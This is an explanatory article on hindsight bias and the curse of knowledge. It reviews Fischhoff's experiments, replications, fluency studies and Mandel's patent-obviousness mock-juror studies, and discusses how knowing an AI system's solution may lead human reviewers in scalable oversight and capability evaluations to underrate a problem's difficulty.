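# Hindsight Bias in Human Evaluation of AI-Generated Solutions, and What It Means for Oversight

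## What is hindsight bias, and which judgements about AI could it affect?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable, or a solution as easier to find, once one knows it. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers on it, on subjects including medical diagnosis, labour disputes and sport. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because people usually judge an AI system's work after reading it, and some of the questions they then answer are about the situation before the work existed.

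In the spring of 2026, Liam Price, an amateur mathematician from the United States, gave the AI model GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an unsolved problem, and the model solved it, as Physics World reported in *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1966, and it concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides any other. According to commenters whom Nature cited, earlier attempts began by rephrasing the problem in the language of probability theory, but the model's solution did not. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the problem "was maybe easier than expected".

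Suppose a reviewer reads a solution like this one, finds it short and correct, and then has to say how hard the problem was. The reviewer can see the right first move, unlike the people who tried the problem and failed. The problem may have been easier than its reputation, or it may only look easier to someone who already has the answer, and rereading the solution will not show which is true.

### Fischhoff's experiments

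In the founding experiments, published in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel passages of about 150 words on episodes they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and fought on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to war in the plains. Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes below the passage: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

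Participants were randomly assigned to five groups. The foresight group read only the passage. The four hindsight groups read the same passage plus a sentence saying which of the four outcomes had occurred, and each group was given a different outcome. Only one outcome had really occurred, so three of these groups received a false report. All participants then assigned the four outcomes probabilities that added up to 100%.

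Students who were not told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. That gap of 23.4 percentage points was the largest of the 24 that Fischhoff measured across four episodes. The smallest was 3.6 and the mean was 10.8. Most groups had about twenty members, so each figure is rough, but students rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24 comparisons. False reports raised their estimates as true ones did, so the students were not just picking up signs of the real outcome in the text.

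Reading an outcome also changed which details people considered important. Fischhoff had the students rate each statement in the passage for relevance on a seven-point scale. In one Hebrew-speaking class, the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.78 among those who read that the British had won and 4.28 among those who read no outcome.

Learning from an outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff accepted that a judge who had seen four such wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, could properly raise the estimate after another Gurkha victory. Two further experiments make it much harder to defend the shift in estimates this way. In one, 80 students read an outcome and had to answer as they would have done without it. The average shift was 9.2 points, not significantly below the original 10.8. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of fellow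 students who had not known the outcome, and the shift was 8.7 points. This second task is closest to that of a reviewer, who also has to say how a problem looked to people without the solution.

### How researchers measure the shift

Psychologists call Fischhoff's arrangement the hypothetical design, because people in the hindsight group answer as if they did not know. Its result is a simple difference:

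Hindsight shift = average judgement of the hindsight group − average judgement of the foresight group

Where the judgement is yes or no, the average is the share of people who say yes. If 30% of people not shown the solution call a problem easy, and 55% of those shown it do, the shift is 25 percentage points. (If people rated difficulty instead, the same bias would appear as a negative number.) Nobody needs to know the right answer to use this method. We cannot know the true probability of a British victory in 1814, but two groups formed at random should agree on average if knowing the outcome makes no difference. However, the shift describes groups, so one reviewer's remark that a problem was easy cannot by itself show that the reviewer is biased.

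In the memory design, the same person answers twice. Fischhoff's paper also reports a study of this kind. On the eve of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. This design requires a written record of the first estimate, which a reviewer doesn't have if they first see a problem together with its solution.

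Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, used both designs in one study with 90 participants. People who did not know the outcome gave it an average probability of 49.8%. Hindsight judgements on scenarios that people had not seen before averaged 58.9%, and people who had first judged in foresight gave an average of 62.8% after learning the outcome. When the hindsight-first participants saw the same scenario again without the outcome on the page, their average fell to 49.2%, although they still knew what had happened. Part of the shift may therefore depend on how people understand the question and what information they are shown. However, the researchers had explained the typical difference between foresight and hindsight judgements at the start, so participants may have given a lower figure because they knew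 it was expected.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

"I knew it all along" can mean several things, and psychologists separate three components:

- **Distorted memory** ("I said it would happen"). People misremember an earlier judgement as closer to the outcome than it was.
- **Felt inevitability** ("It had to happen"). This is a belief about the world, that no other outcome was likely.
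- **Felt foreseeability** ("I knew it would happen"). This is a belief about oneself, that one could have predicted the outcome.

Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, measured memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability on scales from 0 to 100. Participants recalled what they had expected, rated how far the circumstances had determined the outcome, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I knew how the situation would turn out". After an AI produces a proof, a forecaster who had given the model a 20% chance might remember having given it 60%, which is memory distortion. A reviewer might think that somebody was bound to hit on the idea, which is an impression of inevitability. A specialist might think "I would have had that in an afternoon", which is an impression of foreseeability.

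Theorists disagree about how closely the components are related. Roese and Vohs arrange them in a hierarchy, with foreseeability at the top and each level incorporating those below, though they call the evidence for this sparse. In *How many hindsight biases are there?*, Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008) studied political elections and found that memory distortion and the feeling of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated, and sometimes moved in opposite directions. Evidence that people misremember their forecasts is therefore weak evidence that they will call a solution obvious, which is the effect that matters most for reviewers of AI.

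Hindsight can also make an outcome seem less foreseeable. Groß and Bayen describe an earlier experiment in which people who had lost fictitious money on a risky share rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than before. A mathematician who had spent years on a problem might likewise prefer to think that nobody could have seen the answer coming. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that every reviewer will underestimate how hard a problem was.

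### How large is the effect, and does it replicate?

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation of the individual judgements and call the result *d*. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a mean *d* of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If judgements follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that the average judgement made in hindsight is higher than about 65% of those made in foresight. An older analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, which converts to a *d* of about 0.35.

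Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called this effect small and thought the bias less worrying than the literature commonly assumed. They estimated that it might change the decisions of anywhere from none to between 7% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned. A ten-point shift can change a verdict only if it was already close.

Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. Mathematical proofs and software fit none of these categories, so the averages don't directly estimate the effect for them. Of the 95 studies in the meta-analysis, 83 were published, so null results may be underrepresented.

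Newer replications have had mixed results. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, which told participants to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. With 890 people, they found a *d* of 0.60, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. The same team also repeated a related experiment from 1977, in which participants judged the results of scientific studies, and found a *d* of 0.40 with 608 people (FORRT, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*). But when Seda and colleagues ran Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians, they found no significant difference, and pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of only 0.12 (*Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, 2025). The atlas also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar to the abstract of the Brazilian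 study that they may be the same study.

In a 2026 study, Blank and colleagues asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their findings now seemed. Presenters who had registered their plans in advance, which is supposed to guard against hindsight bias, gave much the same answers as those who had not (a correlation of −0.01). The team concluded that the generality of the bias "has been overestimated" (quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*). But nobody assigned the presenters to register or not, and no group judged what to expect without knowing the results, so the study tests a supposed protection more than it tests the bias. Overall, the evidence supports a real effect that is modest on average and varies a good deal between settings, so anyone who expects it in a new setting ought to measure it there.

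### Correctness judgements and counterfactual judgements

One setting where hindsight bias could affect judgements about AI is *scalable oversight*, the use of methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not easily produce or check without help. For example, a second AI system may criticise the first one's answer for a human judge, or a procedure may split a long task into pieces small enough for a person to verify. People can then use the human judgements to train the system or to decide how far to trust it.

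A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI system can do, including whether it can do dangerous things such as break into computer networks. Evaluators set tasks and score the results, but the scores are hard to interpret until somebody has judged how difficult the tasks were.

In both settings, people make two kinds of judgement. A correctness judgement is about whether a given solution is right, so people need to see the solution to make it. A counterfactual judgement is about what people would have thought, found or done without the solution, and knowing the solution can distort that judgement.

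| Question for the reviewer | Kind of judgement | Effect of knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does each step of the proof follow? | Correctness | Gives the reviewer the thing to check |
| How long would a specialist have needed to find it? | Counterfactual | May make the search look shorter |
| Was the idea new, or would others in the field have had it? | Counterfactual | May make the idea look obvious |
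| How likely did this accident seem before it happened? | Counterfactual | May make the risk look plain |

Roese and Vohs make a similar distinction using the example of an X-ray. A doctor treating a patient today should use the latest image, in which the tumour is unmistakable, but that image doesn't show what another doctor could have seen in an earlier one.

Hindsight bias is harder to separate from legitimate learning when the question is difficulty, because a solution does contain evidence about how hard the problem was. If a proof turns out to be two pages long and uses only standard tools, then a short route existed, which nobody could be sure of before. A reviewer who lowers a difficulty estimate for this reason has learned something. But a short route can still be hard to find. Decades of failed attempts are evidence that it was, and they remain evidence after the proof is known.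 Tao's remark may well be right about the length of the route, even if people without the solution would still have needed years to find it.

Fischhoff's students differ from such a reviewer because they chose among four printed outcomes, whereas someone working on an open problem has no list to choose from. Patent law is a closer comparison, because it requires a judgement of whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person before anyone had made it. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), lists patent evaluation and legal adjudication among the practical problems in which researchers in other disciplines have implicated the bias.

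Several neighbouring errors are easy to confuse with hindsight bias:

- **Outcome bias** is rating the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found it even among people who said that outcomes should not count.
- **Anchoring** is staying too close to a starting value, which may have nothing to do with any outcome. Fischhoff suggested it as one possible mechanism of hindsight bias.
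- **Over-reliance on automation** is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It spoils correctness judgements, and a reviewer can be free of it, catch every mistake in a proof, and still underrate how hard the proof was to find.

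## Why does a problem look easier once its solution is known?

Psychologists have proposed several causes, and more than one can affect the same person. Anyone who evaluates AI needs to know which matter most, because they lead to different errors. If the bias comes from misremembering an earlier opinion, a written forecast should correct it. If it comes from how smoothly a solution reads, a reviewer's errors should depend on how the AI system wrote the solution up.

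### Memory and reconstruction

People trying to remember an earlier judgement can recall it directly or, if they can't, reconstruct it from what they know now. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*, describe how knowing the outcome could interfere with both. It might damage the memory of the judgement or make it harder to retrieve. When people reconstruct the judgement, they might start from the outcome and adjust too little.

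The most developed models are SARA (selective activation, reconstruction, and anchoring) and RAFT (reconstruction after feedback with take the best). As Salmen and colleagues explain, both assume that learning the outcome changes how a person's memory represents the case. Suppose a mathematician knows ten techniques that might help with a problem, then reads a proof that uses one of them. That technique now comes to mind first, along with the facts that make it seem suitable, and any attempt to imagine the problem afresh starts from there. Arnold and Lindsay, in *I remember/know/guess that I knew it all along!*, describe a stronger version, in which new information merges with old and erases the earlier state of knowledge.

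Chen and colleagues looked for traces of this process in the brain. Before Taiwan's mayoral elections of 2014, 26 people predicted how the two main candidates would split the vote in each of six cities. Between five and ten weeks after the elections, 24 of them came back and tried to recall their predictions, first in a brain scanner and then on paper. The researchers scored each recollection by how much closer it lay to the result than the prediction had:

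Shift towards the result = |prediction − result| − |recollection − result|

Someone who predicted 55% for a candidate, learned that the candidate had won 65%, and remembered predicting 60% would score 10 − 5 = 5 points.

Recollections moved towards the result in 38% of cases, and 88% of participants had at least one that did. Chance alone could produce the second figure. If a third of recollections landed closer to the result by luck, 91% of people (1 − (2/3)⁶) would have at least one among six. The scans showed more activity in frontal regions that earlier studies had linked to revising a belief, which the team took as a sign of reconstruction. But that comparison used scans from only 19 people, and the same regions may be active for other reasons.

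Reconstruction is the more relevant possibility for reviewers of AI, because someone who first sees a problem together with its solution has no earlier judgement to misremember.

### Sense-making

Once people know how something ended, they look for what led to it. Fischhoff found direct evidence of this when students who read that the British had won rated the detail about British officers learning caution as more relevant.

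Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, give an example from an investment report on Diamond Shamrock. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979. According to the report, an acquisition had cut that figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. The company earned $3.66 a share that year. To a reader who knows this, the remark about the acquisition stands out, but only because it explains the rise. The reader can then add 30 cents to $3.37, get $3.67, and feel that the report already contained the forecast.

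After reading a proof, a reader can go back to the problem statement and find the feature that suggests the first step. Sometimes a specialist would have noticed that feature without the proof. But whether it was a usable hint depends on how many other features looked just as promising, and the proof doesn't list them.

*Hindsight Bias in Relationship Judgments* mentions a more charitable view, that the bias is a by-product of people's ability to update their knowledge and make sense of new information. On this view, a mathematician should come away from a proof with a simple explanation of why it works, because that explanation will help with the next problem. The mistake is to use that explanation to judge what other people could have done before the proof was known.

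### Fluency and the missing experience of difficulty

Fluency is how easily people take something in. People often judge how hard a task is for others by how hard they found it themselves, and this normally works well. The psychologists Kelley and Jacoby studied cases where it fails.

The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes experiments in which participants solved anagrams such as "fscar" and rated how difficult other people would find them. The faster they solved an anagram, the easier they rated it. Some participants had first read a list of words that contained the answers to half of the anagrams. They solved those anagrams faster and also rated them as easier for others, although the others had no such list. A warning alone didn't remove this effect. It disappeared only when participants also had to say whether they recognised each answer from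 the list.

In another condition, participants read the answer immediately before the anagram, "scarf" and then "fscar". Because they had not solved the anagram themselves, they had to judge its difficulty by rules, such as that rare words make harder anagrams. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the time other people needed, and were less accurate than even those of the participants whose experience the word list had distorted. Koriat and Bjork (2005) describe the same result from Kelley and Jacoby's 1996 paper. People predicted an anagram's difficulty for others quite well after solving it, but much less accurately with the solution in front of them.

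Losing the ability to tell which problems are harder is worse than underestimating them all by the same amount. Suppose three problems take people 10, 20 and 60 minutes, and someone who has read the solutions guesses 5, 15 and 55. An evaluator who knew about the shift could correct the guesses by adding five minutes to each. If the reader guesses 15 minutes for all three, no correction will recover which problem was hardest.

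Other experiments show that knowing the answer makes a problem seem easier. Hom and Ciaramitaro (2001), in *GTIDHNIHS* (an anagram of "hindsight"), found that people who saw the solutions rated anagrams as easier than people who had worked on them. The National Research Council also describes demonstrations by Goranson in 1976, in which people pretended to solve puzzles whose answers they already had. They vastly underestimated how long the puzzles took a group that was actually trying to solve them. Similarly, people expect others to recognise a blurred photograph sooner once they themselves know what is in it.

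Anagrams have one-word answers and take seconds or minutes to solve, so these results may not carry over to research problems. Specialists also have better rules for judging difficulty than an undergraduate guessing at word frequencies. The National Research Council advises people to trust their own experience of difficulty unless they have a well-specified theory to replace it, and a mathematician who knows how long twenty similar problems stayed open has at least the beginnings of such a theory.

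### The curse of knowledge

Camerer and colleagues used the phrase "curse of knowledge" for when people fail to set aside what they know as they predict the judgements of people who know less. In their experiment, 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predicted each company's earnings for 1980. Other students later read the same reports with the actual earnings included and estimated the first group's average prediction. They earned money for accuracy, so they had reason to ignore the actual figures.

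The researchers described the error with a simple model:

Estimate = *w* × (what the informed person knows) + (1 − *w*) × (what the uninformed group predicted)

A *w* of 0 means the informed person ignores the extra knowledge, and a *w* of 1 means the person acts as if everybody had it. As an invented example, suppose specialists without the solution would expect a research problem to take 100 hours, and the solution makes 20 hours look sufficient. A reader with a *w* of 0.5 would estimate that the specialists expected 60.

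On average, the students' estimates lay between the two extremes. Payment did not eliminate the bias. Every group in the comparison was paid, so the experiment can't show whether payment reduced the bias slightly. Telling students the correct answer after each estimate made no difference, but when they traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, the bias in their judgements fell by about half.

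Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, studied a situation closer to that of someone reviewing a solution. They gave 14 students up to 600 seconds to solve a puzzle that required an insight. Another 99 students saw the puzzle, about half of them with its solution, and predicted how long a solver would take. Those with the solution predicted 216 seconds on average and those without it 281, while the solvers averaged 422.

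The hindsight shift is therefore −65 seconds. Divided by the spread of the predictions (about 150 seconds), it gives a *d* of roughly 0.43, close to the average of 0.39 across the older literature. But the students without the solution were also 141 seconds too low. Knowing the answer accounts for only about a third of the informed group's total error of 206 seconds, and probably less, because eight of the 14 solvers were still working when time ran out. Hiding the solution from a judge would have removed the smaller part of the mistake. Only having people attempt the puzzle revealed the rest. (The payment rule penalised predictions that were too long, which may have pushed both groups' figures down.)

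The study also had 53 students choose whose predictions their own earnings would depend on. Of these, 33 picked a predictor who knew the solution. They expected predictors who knew the solution to earn more, but those predictors earned less on average ($1.46 against $1.77), though the difference could be chance. In a second experiment, almost a third of the participants paid for a solution that made their predictions worse. If managers think the same way, they will want difficulty ratings from the people who have studied the solution most closely. In a third experiment, the effect shrank as participants gained experience and learned how others had performed. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that feedback had no effect, and may mean that the kind of feedback matters.

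The best-known illustration of the curse of knowledge is Newton's 1990 study. "Tappers" chose a well-known song from a list of 25 and tapped its rhythm on a table for a listener who hadn't seen the list. They estimated that listeners had a 50% chance of naming the song. The actual rate was 2.5%, according to the National ResearchCouncil, though later writers often round it to 3%. Listeners heard only the taps, without the melody, voices and instruments that the tappers imagined.

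The 47.5-point gap compares an estimate with actual performance, so it doesn't measure a hindsight shift. People who didn't know the song might also have guessed too high, as the students without the puzzle's solution did. In *A Nonobvious Comparison*, Mandel (2016) applies the study to patent law and points out that participants in such experiments predict how people as skilled as themselves will respond. Lay jurors, however, have to imagine what was obvious to engineers, who know far more about the field. A generalist faces the same problem when judging what specialists would have found obvious in an AI system's solution.

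The curse of knowledge is probably not a separate cause. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) lists it among the "aliases" of hindsight bias, together with the egocentrism that Kelley and Jacoby studied. In all of these, people find it hard to ignore what they know when they reason from the perspective of someone who doesn't know it. The earnings and puzzle experiments are good evidence that the problem persists when money is at stake, but they don't explain why it occurs. The tapping study suggests one explanation, close to fluency, which is that tappers can't hear the taps without also hearing the tune in their heads.

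### How people understand the question

Some of the shift may come from how experimenters ask the question. People usually mention things in conversation because they are relevant, so participants who see the outcome printed next to the question may reasonably assume that it bears on the answer, even when told to disregard it. Salmen and colleagues proposed this explanation, and it fits their finding that estimates fell back to foresight levels once the outcome was no longer on the page. If learning the outcome had erased what participants knew before, they could hardly have returned to their earlier estimates so easily, unless they were only giving the expected answer.

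The same team followed up about two weeks later, when 64 of the 90 participants answered again without the outcome on the page. By then, each participant knew the outcomes of both scenarios they had judged. They gave the outcome an average probability of 63.2% if they had last judged the scenario with the outcome in view, and 54.2% if they had last judged it without. So people seem to have carried forward their last answer. Participants who said they remembered their earlier answers exactly gave the highest estimates, so confidence in their memory did not protect them from the bias.

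Salmen and colleagues also asked participants whether each answer resembled a typical foresight or a typical hindsight judgement. Their replies were largely unrelated to what they had done. This counts against another proposal, that people deliberately use the information they were told to ignore.

This explanation is more hopeful for evaluators than the memory models are. A reviewer who answers "How hard was this?" with the solution open might give a different estimate after closing it and answering "How many weeks would a specialist have needed?" But the reviewer might also keep a careless first answer. Both suggestions go beyond the data, which came from psychology students judging short scenarios with two possible outcomes.

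### The paths a reader never sees

A solution can leave out most of the search needed to find it. Suppose a problem takes five steps to solve, and four moves look plausible at each step. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible paths. If only one works, a person who tries them in random order without repeating any will need (1,024 + 1) / 2 = 512.5 attempts on average. A person who reads the solution checks five moves. The reader doesn't see the other 15 plausible moves at those steps, or the paths they lead to.

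The contrast between five and 512.5 depends on some strong assumptions. All four moves have to look equally good, exactly one path can work, and the searcher must learn nothing until the end of each attempt. Relaxing these assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| What the searcher faces | Average search |
|---|---|
| One path works, and errors show only at the end | 512.5 paths |
| 16 paths work, and errors show only at the end | about 60 paths |
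| One path works, but a specialist can rule out two moves at every step | 16.5 paths |
| One path works, and a wrong move shows at once | 12.5 moves |

In the last case, the reader is right that the problem was easy. But the written solution could be identical in all four cases, so reviewers can't tell which case applies however carefully they read it. They need information from outside the solution, such as what people tried before and how soon they found out that it had failed.

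The Erdős problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved may be an example. If earlier attempts did begin by restating the problem in terms of probability, the most important alternatives were at the first step, which a reader of the finished proof gets past fastest.

### When the effect shrinks or reverses

Surprise can counteract hindsight bias. People may reason that if a result surprised them, they can't have expected it. But surprise also makes people look for an explanation. If they find one quickly, the result soon seems natural and the surprise fades. If they find none, the surprise stays, and they may conclude that nobody could have foreseen the result. The bias should then disappear or even reverse, with people rating the result as less foreseeable than they would have beforehand.

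This would explain why surprise doesn't push people in one consistent direction. The anagram and puzzle experiments can't test the idea, because everyone immediately understands why their solutions are correct, as with "scarf" for "fscar".

Having worked on a problem also seems to reduce this bias. Hom and Ciaramitaro found that, among people who knew the solutions to anagrams, those who had not tried to solve them judged them easier than those who had. A specialist who spent a year failing to prove a theorem should therefore be less likely to call the proof obvious than a newcomer who only reads it. But having failed also gives the specialist a motive to call the problem hard.

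### Which AI solutions should look too easy?

None of the experiments above used an AI system's work, so what follows is a prediction. Reviewers will probably underrate the difficulty of short, readable solutions, because these are easy to take in, give a single clear explanation, and leave no surprise unexplained. A long or opaque solution may never come to seem natural to the reader, so the hindsight shift will probably be smaller, and it could vanish or reverse. For example, a proof that runs to thousands of lines of computer-checked code might look harder than it was if most of its length comes from the format rather than the idea.

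To test whether clear writing makes a problem look easier, researchers could prepare two versions of the same solution, with the same steps in the same order, one written clearly and the other badly. They could give each version to a randomly chosen group of reviewers and ask how long specialists without the solution would have needed. The problem is equally hard in both cases, so if the clear version produced lower estimates, the writing would be the cause. Comparing short solutions with long ones would not be a fair test, because short solutions may really be easier to find. In the calculation above, ten steps instead of five would raise the number of paths from 1,024 to more than a million.

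Clear explanations help supervisors find mistakes in an AI system's work. If the prediction is right, clear explanations would also lead supervisors to underestimate what the system had done, so of two equally capable systems, the one that explained its work better would look less capable.

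## How much does seeing an invention change whether mock jurors call it obvious?

In the published experiments, people who had seen an invention were 22 to 52 percentage points more likely to call it obvious than people who had seen only the problem it solves. These shifts are large for hindsight research, and the task is closer to reviewing an AI system's solution than anagrams or almanac questions are. Critics accept that seeing the invention changes people's answers, but doubt that it makes those answers worse.

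### The legal test

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention for 20 years. Section 103 of the US Patent Act bars a patent on a new invention that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. People would make obvious advances anyway, so a patent on one would impose the costs of a monopoly and give the public little in return.

Jurors in a patent case, like people who review an AI system's work, see a finished solution and have to judge how the problem looked to someone who didn't have that solution. But jurors also hear lawyers argue both sides and have to presume that the patent is valid, and reviewers usually do neither.

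Karshtedt (2021) explains in *Nonobviousness* that decision-makers must judge obviousness by the state of the field on the application's effective filing date, even if the dispute reaches them long afterwards. Similarly, someone who asks whether specialists would have found an AI system's proof needs to specify the date and whether those specialists could have used AI. Perritt (2026) warns that if the law's imaginary skilled worker has generative AI tools, every invention may become obvious.

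Patent law has no precise definition of "obvious". According to Mandel's *The Non-Obvious Problem*, the Supreme Court had decided eight cases on the non-obviousness requirement by 2008 without saying how big a step an inventor has to take. Judge Learned Hand called an earlier version of the standard "as fugitive, impalpable, wayward, and vague a phantom" as any in law. If 24% of a group of mock jurors call an invention obvious, that figure partly reflects how strictly they interpret the word. The difference between the groups with and without hindsight is therefore more informative than either group's figure alone.

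Mandel proposed a more exact standard, which is how likely a person of ordinary skill working on the problem would have been to come up with the invention. He also noted that inventions can be hard for different reasons. Post-it notes were hard to think of but easy to make. Everybody can think of an HIV vaccine, but nobody knows how to make one. Several inventors had built light bulbs before Edison, but their filaments soon burned out. An AI system's proof of a famous conjecture is more like the vaccine, because mathematicians already knew what they wanted to prove. The inventions in the experiments below are closer to Post-it notes, and this kind may look easiest in hindsight because a single sentence conveys the whole idea.

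### How courts try to keep hindsight out

Courts worried about hindsight long before psychologists measured it. *Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) describes an 1897 appeal over an improvement to the sewing machine. The judges wrote that "it seems now to have been a very simple thing to do", but they upheld the patent. Manufacturers had employed many skilled mechanics for 20 years, and none had thought of the improvement. One company had since used it in more than nine million machines.

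Lawyers call this kind of evidence "secondary considerations". It includes a long-felt need for a solution, the failure of others to find one, and commercial success. These facts could help because they come from outside the solution.

In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court set out a framework for deciding whether an invention was obvious. Before judging this, the decision-maker must establish what the field already knew (the "prior art"), how the invention differs from it, and what level of skill was ordinary. The Court added that secondary considerations might help guard against hindsight.

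In the same opinion, the Court seems to have lapsed into hindsight bias itself. Graham had rearranged the parts of a plough so that it broke less often, but nobody fully understood at the time why the new arrangement worked better. During the lawsuit, his lawyer suggested that it let the shank flex along its whole length. The Court replied that a skilled person who knew flexing was useful "would immediately see that the thing to do was what Graham did". But Lunney and Johnson point out that people learned the importance of flexing from Graham's plough.

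The Federal Circuit, which hears most US patent appeals, relied on a stricter safeguard called the teaching, suggestion or motivation test. Under this test, an invention that combined existing things counted as obvious only if there had been some reason to combine them. The reason could come from a document, the nature of the problem, or what skilled people knew. Critics said the test protected obvious combinations that nobody had bothered to write down. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court acknowledged that hindsight distorts these decisions but refused to make the test a strict requirement. Courts still use it as a flexible guide.

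Results in court changed along with these rules. In infringement appeals from the 1940s to 1982, obviousness was the reason for about 65% of patent holders' defeats. Lunney and Johnson found that under the Federal Circuit this share fell to less than 5% in 2005, then rose to nearly 20% after *KSR*. *Cycles of Obviousness* (Holte and Sichelman, 2019) also reports a substantial rise in findings of obviousness after the ruling. Parties choose which disputes to take to court, so these changes may partly reflect different cases rather than different judging.

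### Mandel's experiments

The legal scholar Gregory Mandel ran the first experiments on hindsight in patent decisions and published them as *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006) and *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007). His participants, whom Lunney and Johnson describe as law students, acted as mock jurors. They read roughly one page describing a field, its prior art and a problem an inventor was working on. Mandel adapted the scenarios from real patents challenged in court, and chose inventions a lay person could easily understand.

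In one scenario, the inventor wanted to teach baseball players to pitch without individual coaching. The solution was a ball with the finger positions for different pitches marked on its surface. In another, the inventor wanted a fishing lure with a salty taste, and the solution was to mix salt into the plastic. The foresight group read only the background and the problem. The hindsight group read the same text plus a final sentence that revealed the invention. Both groups judged whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill.

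| Scenario | Obvious in foresight | Obvious in hindsight | Hindsight shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball, first study | 24% | 76% | 52 |
| Baseball, two studies pooled | 34% | 71% | 37 |
| Fishing lure, higher published figure | 23% | 59% | 36 |
| Fishing lure, lower published figure | 23% | 54% | 31 |
| Second study, no hint in the prior art | 42% | 71% | 29 |
| Second study, with a hint in the prior art | 49% | 85% | 36 |

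The published accounts of these results differ. Lunney and Johnson report the first study's figures as 24% in foresight and 76% in hindsight for the baseball, and 23% and 59% for the lure. In 2016, Mandel reported 34% and 71% for the baseball, after combining two identical studies, and 23% and 54% for the lure. Pooling explains why the baseball's foresight figure rose, but neither article explains the five-point difference for the lure. The second study's figures come from a summary by the patent lawyer Peter Zura, *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006). If the second study's no-hint scenario was the baseball again, the pooled hindsight figure should be slightly above 71%, since the two results combined were 76% and 71%. The shift is still large, but the 52-point figure is the highest of several and shouldn't be quoted alone.

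A rough conversion to *d* allows comparison with the older literature. If people's impressions of how obvious an invention is follow a bell curve, and everybody uses the same cut-off for calling it "obvious", the first baseball result gives a *d* of about 1.4, the pooled result about 1.0, and the lure between 0.8 and 1.0. The average in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues was 0.39.

Mandel called the bias greater in patent decisions than in other legal judgements, where experiments had found shifts of 24 to 34 points. The first baseball result is clearly above that range, but the pooled baseball shift of 37 points is only just above it, and the lower figure for the lure is within it. On the combined evidence, patent decisions seem to be among the more affected kinds of legal decision, but not exceptionally so.

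Half of the scenarios in the second study explicitly suggested combining the earlier inventions, which is a good legal reason to call the result obvious. This suggestion raised the share of participants who said "obvious" by 7 points in foresight (from 42% to 49%) and 14 points in hindsight (from 71% to 85%). Revealing the invention raised the share by 29 points without the suggestion and 36 points with it. Knowing the solution, which participants were supposed to disregard, therefore had between two and a half and four times the effect of evidence they were supposed to use.

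In *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), Zura reports that hindsight participants who called an invention obvious were more confident in their answer than foresight participants were. A reviewer's confidence that a problem was easy is therefore poor evidence that it was easy.

### Warnings and legal frameworks

Mandel also tested whether the courts' safeguards worked on mock jurors. Some members of the hindsight group read a warning, based on model jury instructions, that described hindsight bias and told them to avoid it. Others received instructions on the *Graham* framework or on the teaching, suggestion or motivation test. None of these significantly reduced the shift. The result for the warning agrees with Fischhoff's early experiment, in which students told to answer as if they did not know the outcome still showed most of the original effect.

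In the abstract of his first paper, Mandel also says that secondary considerations do not cure the bias. But when he later listed the methods he had tested, he named only the warning, the *Graham* framework and the teaching, suggestion or motivation test, so that claim may rest on argument rather than a separate experiment. This matters for AI because one secondary consideration, a record of who had tried a problem and failed, is often the best outside evidence of the problem's difficulty.

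Instructing mock jurors on the teaching, suggestion or motivation test did not make them more likely to call an invention nonobvious, whether or not the prior art contained a hint. Mandel concluded that the test did not cause the errors its critics in *KSR* complained of, and that he had no evidence it prevented the errors its supporters feared.

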